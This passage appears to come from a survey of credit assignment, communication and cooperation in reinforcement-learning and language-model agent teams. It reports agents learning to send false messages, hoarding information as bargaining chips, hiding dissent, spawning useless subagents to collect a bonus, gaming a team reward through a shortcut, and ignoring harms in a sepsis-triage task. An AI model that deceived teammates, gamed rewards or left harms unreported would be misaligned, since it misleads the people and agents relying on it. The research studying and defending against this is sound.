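Lower precision doesn't always hurt this team. He and colleagues prove that a doubtful claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, a threshold of only about 5% for the untrained team of four. But with eight agents, training on the joint reward lowered F1 itself, which was what they were all rewarded for. Shapley credit counted each false claim against the agent that made it. It did best here even though it isn't factored, perhaps because a clear but somewhat biased signal can teach more in 40 training steps than an unbiased but noisy one.

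Individual credit isn't always necessary. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of up to nine agents, all copies of one model, and gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. They used large batches, penalised teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, and in some tasks discarded runs that earned nothing, to discourage inaction. They did not compare this with individual credit, and they doubt that the method alone would work for teams of hundreds. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that directs groups of subagents, had trained only the coordinating agent because they were unsure how to divide the credit.

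### Separate rewards that serve the team better

The difference reward changes an agent's signal but not its ranking of its own actions. Liu, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan went further and gave agents rewards that rank actions differently from the team. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, they separate two jobs that a reward function does. An "objective" reward measures how well the team has done, and a "guidance" reward is what an agent tries to maximise when it plans. The designer's problem is to choose guidance rewards R₁, …, Rₙ so as to maximise

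E[objective reward per step, when each agent i plans with Rᵢ]

If the agents could plan perfectly, no other reward would guide them better than the objective reward. But they can look only a few steps ahead, and they can't talk to each other.

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea on two agents in a small grid. The team earns 1 for each piece of food it gathers and loses reward while its shelter is broken. The shelter has a 30% chance of breaking at each step, so one agent should stay to repair it while the other looks for food. Each agent's guidance reward was the objective reward plus a coefficient times a novelty score, which was higher for places the agent hadn't visited recently. The agents adjusted their coefficients during the run in whichever direction raised the objective reward.

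In most runs, one agent learned a positive coefficient and explored for food, while the other learned a negative one and stayed near the shelter. For any amount of computing time per decision, including the time spent learning the coefficients, these agents earned far more objective reward than agents that planned with the objective reward itself. Agents that had to share one learned coefficient earned almost as much as agents that each learned their own.

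In another task, where two agents had to corner a prey together, the shared coefficient worked better than separate ones. Separate rewards therefore help most when the agents need different roles. They matter less when agents can plan further ahead. At the greatest planning depth in the food task, agents with the plain objective reward divided the work at least as well.

### What a mismatched signal puts at risk

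These guidance rewards are not factored. The food gatherer can raise its own by walking to an empty corner, which does nothing for the team. They still work because the objective reward keeps correcting the coefficients. Without that correction, the agents would have separate objectives, and the proof that no agent gains by lying or sabotage would no longer apply.

A small mismatch does limited damage, just as a small difference in utilities allows only a small gain from lying. But a badly fitted signal can be worse than plain shared credit. Deshmukh and colleagues tried COSAC on a game in which the reward depends only on how two agents' actions combine. With one value per action, regret was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for plain shared credit. Adding a value for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084.

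Signals that reward something other than the team's result are harder to bound. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reward influence, and a persuasive false statement can change the next step as much as a true one. They also keep the reward for a correct final answer, which limits the incentive to mislead but does not remove it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that coordinating agents given a bonus for parallel work have started subagents that did nothing useful, just to collect it. Kimi's developers countered this by also rewarding subtasks that the subagents finish.

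## What trained agents communicate under shared and separate rewards

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to do more of whatever has raised their reward. Researchers don't tell these agents to be honest or to lie, so they can give them a message channel, vary the reward, and see what the agents learn to communicate. A 2018 experiment did this with agents that had to invent a language, and a 2020 experiment changed the reward of one member of a team that already had one.

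### Two agents divide a pile of food

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a random pile of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own value for each kind, from 0 to 10 per item, and couldn't see the other's. The agents took turns to propose a division or accept the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random, because an agent that knew which turn was the last could wait until then to make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

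The researchers could open or close two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. The other was a cheap-talk channel, which carried strings of symbols with no agreed meaning. When only the cheap-talk channel was open, an agent had to accept or reject proposals it couldn't see.

Agent A's reward had the general form

αR_A + βR_B

where R_A is the value of what A gets and R_B the value of what B gets. For agent B, the two weights change places. Self-interested agents have α = 1 and β = 0. If both weights are 1, both agents receive the same sum, so it is a joint reward. Cao and colleagues call these agents prosocial. With β between 0 and 1 and α at 1, the agents share part of their rewards but still have separate objectives.

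One recorded game shows how the weights α and β affect an agent's choice. The pile held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, worth 1, 7 and 9 points each to A and 7, 0 and 10 points each to B. At first, A proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry, which gave A 44 points and B 28. After a message from B, A gave up the strawberry, which left A with 35 points and B with 38. A lost 9 points and B gained 10, so A's reward changed by 10β − 9α, a gain of 1 for a prosocial agent and a loss of 9 for a self-interested one. An agent with α = 1 would make the change only if β was above 0.9.

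After training, the agents achieved the following fractions of the best possible joint reward:

| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Cheap talk helped the prosocial agents but not the self-interested ones, which mostly repeated a single symbol. The self-interested agents didn't lie, because their symbols never acquired a meaning. In most of their games one agent took everything, though they learned to compromise when they could see binding proposals.

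### How much the small gap proves

Communication raised the prosocial agents' score from 0.95 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The gain looks small partly because agents can do well at this game without messages. If item values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a proposer that keeps every kind of item it values above 5 and gives away the rest would achieve about 93% of the best joint reward. A proposer that takes everything would achieve about 73%, which is close to what the self-interested agents achieved.

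Cao and colleagues trained each kind of pair 20 times and tested each on 128 games. They report a standard deviation of 0.11 for the silent prosocial agents, but don't make clear whether it describes the variation between games or between training runs. If it describes the variation between games, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, but if it describes the variation between the 20 training runs, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and chance could explain it.

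A higher score with a channel is also weak evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they send nothing meaningful. They add that agents, including those in this experiment, can pass information through the number of turns they take. The "silent" agents may therefore still have exchanged some information.

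The messages themselves provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' hidden values from the symbols they had sent:

| Agents | A's values guessed correctly | B's values guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% |
| Self-interested | 21% | 25% |
| Guessing without messages | 20% | 20% |

In the prosocial pair, only B revealed its values. A used B's values and its own to work out the division. The team lost nothing when A withheld its values, because B didn't need them.

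*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes two conditions for a channel to be in use. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or intends to do. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does. The guessing test shows that B signalled. The evidence that A listened is less direct. The symbols also raised the network's accuracy in predicting the accepted division from 57% to 80%. A firmer test would be to replace B's message mid-game and check whether A's proposal changed.

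The joint reward didn't ensure that agents learned to communicate well. Prosocial agents did slightly worse when they could see each other's proposals, with or without cheap talk, than when they had no channel at all. Cao and colleagues suspect that training got stuck on a poor use of the proposals.

A prosocial agent is also easy to exploit if its partner doesn't share its reward. In another test, one agent trained with a community of ten, some prosocial and some self-interested. When a self-interested agent moved first, saw only proposals and had a single prosocial partner in the community, it took 81% of everything it valued from that partner, or 96% if it could tell its partners apart.

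Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel in support, although that theory allows vague messages between agents whose interests are close. Later work has weakened the conclusion. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that partly competing agents do learn to communicate with standard methods, and that they communicate more when they have more interests in common. Self-interested agents also learned to communicate in the negotiation game after a small change to its rules. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) simulated self-interested agents that interact with their neighbours in a network, and found that cheap talk helped to sustain cooperation even when some choices were random. Agents therefore do not need an equal share in the reward to exchange useful messages, but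 both sides need to gain something from them.

### One self-interested member in a trained team

The self-interested negotiators had no listener to deceive, because neither agent had ever learned to rely on the other's symbols. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started with agents that did rely on each other. They used three tasks on simulated grids:

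- Coverage: six agents explore a map full of obstacles. An agent earns 1 for each cell that it is the first to enter.
- Split coverage: six agents start in the left half of a map, but only cells in the right half earn a reward. A single gap connects the halves.
- Path planning: 16 agents cross a small warehouse to reach their own goals, and no two can occupy the same cell. An agent earns 1 for each step it spends at its goal.

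Each agent's network turned the agent's observations into a list of numbers and sent it to the agents within range. Those agents combined it with their own observations and passed on the result. Each agent earned a separate reward, but training adjusted all the agents, including their messages, to increase the sum of the rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then retrained one agent to increase only its own reward, while the others' rules stayed fixed. In a comparison run, this agent couldn't send messages.

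The table gives average rewards. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the cooperative agents and the second is for the self-interested agent.

| Task | Cooperative team | Self-interested agent can't send | Self-interested agent can send | After the team trains further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
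| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. The other agents earned less than the members of a team trained without a communication channel, who averaged 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct observations from messages, using pairs of the two from the cooperative agents. They then applied it to new messages from all the agents. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had seen. The self-interested agent misreported which cells it had covered or, in path planning, where its goal was.

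The decoder interprets messages using the team's own code, so "truthful" here means that the code represented the observation consistently. A message that decodes wrongly might be noise rather than a lie that could mislead the listeners. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore also decoded the listeners' internal picture of the coverage map, and found that the self-interested agent's messages made that picture inaccurate.

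The agent was self-interested but not malicious, since its reward didn't depend on the others doing badly. Yet the others lost at least as much as it gained. In the two coverage tasks, their combined loss roughly equalled its gain. In path planning, the agent gained 19.9 by sending messages, while each of the other 15 agents lost 19.1, or about 287 in total. Separate objectives led to lies only when the agents competed for the same cells. When the researchers put the agent in a separate half of the map, where its cells were of no use to the others, it didn't learn to send harmful messages. The distortions were milder in later experiments with language models. In one case, described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with both joint and individual incentives shifted the values it reported by a single step.

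The self-interested agent's lies stopped working once the other agents resumed training alongside it. The team recovered most of its loss, and the self-interested agent did worse than when it couldn't send messages at all. A receiver that learns from results will discount a sender whose messages mislead it, much as a listener discounts a speaker they know is biased. But the recovery took much more training, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case in which both sides keep adapting. A team that first meets a deceptive agent after training has ended has to recognise it during the task.

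### Sharing rewards within smaller teams

A designer can also share rewards within groups instead of across the whole population. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams and gave each agent the average of its team's rewards. The agents sent no messages, so the results concern cooperation, not truthfulness.

Radke and colleagues first asked how often teammates must meet for this to work. In each encounter, an agent can cooperate, which takes c from its own reward and gives its partner b, where b is larger than c. Alternatively, it can keep c and give nothing. Let ν be the probability that the partner is a teammate. If two teammates split the result of their encounter equally, cooperating raises an agent's reward by (b − c)/2, whatever the partner does. With an outsider, the agent loses c. Cooperating is worthwhile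 on average if

ν × (b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν) × c

which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With c = 1, teammates must account for at least a third of an agent's encounters when b = 5, and at least two thirds when b = 2.

This condition is probably too strict for the simulations that followed, in which 30 agents averaged their rewards over the whole team, not just the pair. This shrinks the gain from helping a teammate and the loss from helping an outsider by the same factor, so the same reasoning gives a threshold of c/b, which is 1/5 for b = 5.

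The condition also assumes that an agent decides before it knows whom it has met. The simulated agents saw their partner's team first, so they could choose to help only teammates. They learned to do that with b = 2, but with b = 5 or b = 10 they learned to help outsiders too, and agents under every division into teams earned almost as much as agents who all shared one reward. This happened even where teammates met too rarely to satisfy either threshold. The formula identifies when shared rewards make cooperation worthwhile in a single encounter, but it doesn't fully predict what agents will learn to do.

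In a second game, Cleanup, six agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if one of them cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. Agents with separate rewards left most of the cleaning undone. Agents split into two teams of three or three teams of two earned more than six agents with one joint reward.

The team of six collected fewer apples because its agents learned a worse division of work. The joint reward didn't prevent a better one, since the six could have behaved in any way the smaller teams did. The six usually ended up with four cleaners and two pickers, while the smaller teams settled on two cleaners and four pickers in total, which kept the river clean and yielded more apples. Credit assignment is also easier in smaller teams, which may have helped them learn to divide the work. A drawback of the smaller teams was that, with three teams of two, one team did no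 cleaning and relied on the two cleaners from the other teams.

### Recognising a member that doesn't cooperate

A joint reward has no effect on a member that doesn't maximise it, such as a robot with a broken sensor or one that an attacker has taken over. The designer therefore has to protect the other members from such a member.

One approach is for each agent to estimate how likely its teammates are to be cooperative. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% suspicion that a teammate is faulty. A sound teammate's reports turn out wrong 10% of the time, and a faulty one's half the time. After one wrong report, the probability of a fault is

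0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36

and after two it is 0.74. The robot should now rely less on this teammate, but it would still be wronging a sound one about a quarter of the time.

This calculation requires the robot to check reports against the facts, which it often can't do. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, check them against the sender's behaviour instead. They used Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. Their method works as follows:

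1. The sender transmits its observation in a readable form.
2. The receiver works out what it would do itself if it had made that observation.
3. It compares this with what the sender actually does. If the sender's action looks much worse, the receiver records it as inconsistent.
4. Trust starts at 100% and rises or falls with the record. The lower it is, the less likely the receiver is to use the sender's messages.

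For example, if a robot reports an unexplored corridor on its left and then turns right, the other agents trust it less. The method assumes that the agents have the same rules or can consult each other's rules. A liar could escape detection by acting as if its false report were true, but it might then have to give up what it hoped to gain.

Piazza and Behzadan compared this trust method with a filter that had learned what the team's messages normally look like and rejected unusual ones. Under ideal conditions, the two did about equally well. But when the team trained further, its messages changed, and the filter began to reject honest ones. The trust method kept working because it depends on agents' actions. However, it distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one.

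In another run, Piazza and Behzadan had the self-interested agent send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when that agent sent nothing, so most of the damage had come from the false messages rather than competition for cells.

### Training with unreliable teammates, and its price

Designers can also prepare a team by making some of its members misbehave during training. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat every teammate as possibly faulty or malicious. Each agent acts on the beliefs it forms about the others. The agents train against the worst behaviour the method can find.

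Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object that most unreliable teammates are not the worst possible ones. A team that has prepared only for an expert saboteur may react badly to a broken motor. They therefore grade misbehaviour by its severity:

η = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is what an ordinary cooperative team earns, V is what it earns when one member misbehaves in a given way, and V_min is what it earns when that member does the most damage it can. If these are 100, 70 and 20, the severity is (100 − 70)/(100 − 20), or about 0.38.

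Kazari and Dán divide the scale into four levels. For each level, they train an adversary to harm the current team as much as possible within that level. The team trains against all four adversaries and also without one. A separate network estimates from past observations whether a teammate is misbehaving, which one, and how severely, and each agent uses this estimate when choosing its actions.

Kazari and Dán tested the result in four simulated environments. The table covers two of them, a task in which five agents gather food and a battle between five allied units and a computer opponent in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker tries to minimise the team's reward, and none of the methods was trained against it. The food rewards are converted back from Kazari and Dán's rescaled scores.

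| Training | Food reward, all cooperative | Food reward, one attacker | Battles won, all cooperative | Battles won, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.48 | 96% | 0% |
| Li, Guo and colleagues' method | 0.60 | 0.45 | 96% | 35% |
| Kazari and Dán's method | 0.74 | 0.52 | 98% | 72% |
| Trained against this very attacker | 0.74 | 0.57 | 100% | 75% |

The columns for fully cooperative teams show how much reward protected teams lose when everyone is honest. In the battle, they lost hardly any. In the food task, teams trained with Li, Guo and colleagues' method earned about 18% less than those with ordinary training, and teams trained with two other earlier methods earned 8% and 12% less. A team that expects sabotage may avoid plans that depend on every member, and these are often the best plans for an honest team. In the food task, Li, Guo and colleagues' team didn't do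 better than an ordinary one when the attacker appeared, either.

Kazari and Dán's method matched or slightly exceeded ordinary training in all four environments when everyone cooperated, although it has to train several adversaries as well as the team. Without the beliefs, the team won 33% of battles against the attacker instead of 72%. In an environment where three agents had to spread out over landmarks, leaving out the beliefs also lowered a fully cooperative team's rescaled score from 1.00 to 0.81, probably because the agents could not tell that they could rely on each other.

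Even the best defence doesn't recover all the reward lost to an attacker. In the food task, one attacker among five agents still reduced the reward from 0.74 to 0.52, and a team trained against that specific attacker reached only 0.57. The training also assumes that at most one member misbehaves and that this member keeps the same aim throughout a task.

These attackers do harm through their actions, and protection against false messages is less developed. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) notes that a lost message only withholds information, whereas a manipulated one misleads the receiver and can distort how it interprets later messages. Methods for coping with delayed or missing messages generally treat every message that arrives as authentic, so a team that uses them can still be deceived.

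## Language-model agents told to serve one goal

Designers of language-model teams often state the shared goal in the prompt, such as "maximise the group's revenue", instead of defining a reward function. The proof that team members gain nothing by lying assumes that each agent's utility is the team utility, but the prompt doesn't guarantee this.

A designer can tell an agent a goal by writing it into the prompt. The designer can also reward the agent for the goal, either by training the model on the results or by stating a payoff that depends on them. A stated payoff is a weaker reward because nothing happens to the model when its score rises. An agent acts on the goal when it chooses whatever advances it. It holds the goal as a utility, rather than just an instruction, if its choices rank the options as that utility does, including in situations the prompt doesn't mention.

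### Information that is free to share

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of one language model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can send as many requests and pieces as they like and keep a copy of everything they send.

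The prompt tells every agent to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate. A completed task earns $10,000, which a revenue board credits to the agent that submitted it. If agent i submits xᵢ tasks, its own payoff and the team utility are

Rᵢ = 10,000 × xᵢ and W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Sending a piece can raise W but leaves the sender's own payoff unchanged. An agent that maximised W would answer every request, while a self-interested agent would have no direct reason to answer or refuse. Withholding a piece could benefit the self-interested agent only indirectly, by pushing another agent into a trade.

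Under the best policy, each agent requests what it lacks from every holder, answers every request, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A pair of tasks then takes two rounds, so ten agents finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, which serves as the optimum.

The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When software sends all the requests, the agents still decide whether to reply, so a low score should indicate unwillingness. When software answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score indicates inability. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum. Its last two columns are for teams that received extra rules or a bonus.

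| Model | Instruction only | Software sends requests | Software answers requests | Explicit rules | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
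| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

These models are all from 2025 and well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are dated. The scores still show that one instruction can produce very different behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the optimum and o3 reached only 17%, although o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when software answered its requests. General ability didn't predict the results, but eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

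The test for unwillingness is harder to interpret than the test for inability. o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, and an agent that is just unwilling to share shouldn't do so much worse because its teammates ask more often. Its agents still answered 77% of requests in that condition, but they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 95% normally. The many automatic requests may have distracted them from their own work.

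The private notes that agents wrote before acting help distinguish the cases. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. A note may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. Still, o3's notes are consistent with its scores, while o3-mini's notes give little evidence that it was unwilling.

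GPT-5-mini's output doubled when the explicit rules spelled out the best policy in three steps. o3's output nearly tripled when the bonus paid $1,000, or 10% of a task's revenue, for each piece sent. An agent that held the team utility would already have been sending everything, so the bonus should have made little difference. o3 apparently gave its own stated payoff some weight, though it may also have read the bonus as a hint about what the designers wanted. Even with the bonus, it completed less than half of the possible tasks.

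### Private answers and public statements

Agents also withhold information when a team must make a joint decision. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which every agent knows some common facts and one private clue, and only the pooled clues reveal the right answer. Across 15 models, teams repeatedly reached wrong answers, and larger or better-reasoning models weren't reliably better at pooling information.

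*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which four copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. One agent knew that Bayview Warehouse had lost half its roof, two knew of serious damage at Central Depot, and the fourth knew that only Hilltop Storage had a full staff. Before training, two agents never mentioned their clues, and all four chose Bayview. After training that rewarded useful information, the team discussed the damage to the depot and chose Hilltop. The task was the same both times, so the change came from the reward, but one example can't establish how often training has this effect.

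Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured how often agents hide disagreement. In each round, they compared the answer an agent gave its team with the answer it gave separately when told that nobody else would see it. They define withholding dissent as stating the majority's answer after privately giving a different one. This goes further than staying silent because the agent also misreports its own view.

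Their model explains when a correct minority can win over a mistaken team. Suppose almost everyone is wrong. An agent with the right answer hides it with probability c, and if it does, it adopts the majority's answer privately too with probability a. If it speaks up, its dissent adds γ correct agents on average, after subtracting any correct agents that change to the wrong answer. Each correct agent therefore becomes

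1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

correct agents in the next round. The minority grows if this number is above 1, which happens when c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. The minority grows by 16% a round if agents hide 40% of their disagreements and shrinks by 17% if they hide 70%.

In tests with nine models, an instruction to answer honestly reduced withholding and an instruction to value cohesion increased it. The further a team was above its limit, the less it gained from discussion. Honest statements weren't always enough for the team to succeed. When the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini's teams gained more from discussion. The other three models in that test, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already said in public what they answered in private.

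Models that reason before answering often stated their disagreement, but they also readily adopted the majority's answer, which lowers c*. They tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. An agent that does this can mislead a team whose goal it shares, even if every statement it makes is truthful. Turning reasoning off made the models' private answers more stable and increased the gain from discussion.

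### Helping a teammate at a price

In these tests, agents lost nothing by helping. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) made agents give up a lot to help, using Holmström's model of partners who share a result but each bear the burden of their own effort.

Two agents must each choose an option in their own case. Each can see what its options are worth, but one option is unsafe, and only its teammate can find out which. An agent can use its turn on an easy question worth 0.35 to itself, or it can give up k to look up the unsafe option in its teammate's case and then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents make the right final choice.

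To isolate the incentive, Malenfant first scripted the partner so that the team succeeded exactly when the tested agent looked up the danger. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Looking up the danger therefore gave the agent α − k, and answering the easy question gave it 0.35. The agent gains by helping only if its share is above

α* = 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. Below it, the helper loses by helping, but the team still benefits because it gains 1 and gives up only 0.45.

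Three models switched close to this threshold. The last three columns give the percentage of decisions in which they helped when helping left them 0.05 worse off, equally well off, and 0.05 better off.

| Model | Average distance from α* | Helps at a small loss | Helps when indifferent | Helps at a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | over 99% |
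| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Other choices followed the stated payoff much less closely. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the teammate's safety first. Opus 4.8 helped in only 15% of decisions just below the threshold, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger, which no fixed weight on the teammate's welfare would explain. o3 bargained over information despite having a team goal, and Fable 5 gave up some of its private payoff, so what each agent would maximise could not be predicted from its prompt alone.

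Nor did behaviour carry over from one version of the game to another. In the full game, no partner follows a script, and each agent gets 0.15 for its own correct choice and 0.50 if the team succeeds. With k = 0.10, the payoffs are as follows:

| | The other agent helps | The other agent answers its easy question |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| You answer your easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

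It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to help, and also for neither to help. An agent should help only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will. Fable 5 had nearly always helped when paired with a scripted partner, but it now helped in 27% of decisions. Its teams never succeeded, while Sol's teams always did.

With k = 0.20, mutual help is no longer an equilibrium. An agent whose partner helps gets 0.45 by helping too and 0.50 by not helping, although both agents do worse if neither helps than if both do. Sol still helped in 78% of decisions. It had followed its own payoff almost exactly with a scripted partner, but here it gave more weight to the joint result. At k = 0.40, where both agents do better if neither helps, Sol's rate of helping fell to 4%.

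### A team reward earned without messages

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores and rewrites its own prompt. The score was the team's average payoff. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its use of the lookup fell from 51% to 0.3%.

Muse had found a shortcut. The option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so an agent could pick the second highest without looking up the dangers. Two agents that did this and also answered their easy questions could earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 each for two that looked up the dangers and warned each other. The theorem that full reporting is optimal applies when sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff, but here finding something to report reduced an agent's payoff by 0.45.

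The shortcut failed when the pattern changed. The optimised prompts succeeded in 12.5% of runs when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and in none when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. Muse's original policy succeeded in 89% and 100% of runs in the same two conditions.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses sets of cases that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. It gives credit for a lookup only if the lookup beats the best alternative in every version. With prompts produced this way, Muse looked up the danger and succeeded every time, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models still lost information after the lookup. OLMo-7B used the lookup 99% of the time in the original game, but its teams succeeded in only 42% of runs, because some warnings never led to the right final choice.

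Opus 4.8 helped in 90% of decisions in a team of two but only 15% in a team of ten. Part of this drop may be sensible, because the team is rewarded only if everyone helps. In a team of ten, helping is worthwhile only if each of the nine others is about 98.8% likely to help. Sol still helped in 96% of decisions, but its teams of ten succeeded only 69% of the time, close to the 66% expected if ten agents each help independently 96% of the time.

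### Diffusion of responsibility

The payoff stated to Opus 4.8 made helping risky in a large group, but members of a team can also leave a problem to each other when none of them would lose by solving it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Aligning AI Teams* by checking whether a model that steps in to stop a harm when working alone still does so in a group.

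Researchers compared a single agent with a manager and eight coders, all using the same model and working towards the same goals. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

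No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27, for an average of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

so the agents had to decide how much money a caught case was worth. In effect, the instruction named two components of a utility and left out the weights. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's compromise as their standard, which is a choice about values and not a calculated optimum.

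Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves when working alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

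The manager had divided the program into eight parts. Each coder could finish its part correctly without anyone running the whole program on real patients. When agents did notice that the program was missing cases, they sometimes ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to a colleague. None of this requires lying or a conflict of interest. An agent that sees the failures and doesn't report them is withholding information, but it gains nothing from this.

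Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, a drop of 84%. The researchers had assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so the 84% doesn't show how much of the gap the behaviours caused. For the recommender, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 16%, which could be due to chance.

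The experiments with team structure are stronger evidence. The table gives average gains over the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

| Change | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's code. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Group chat made a large difference for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

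On the recommender, the lead and the specification together brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent. In team theory's terms, the lead repaired the joint policy. The original plan had a rule for writing each part but none for checking the result, and eight agents with the right goal did not supply one. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models might respond differently.

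### One agent for each user

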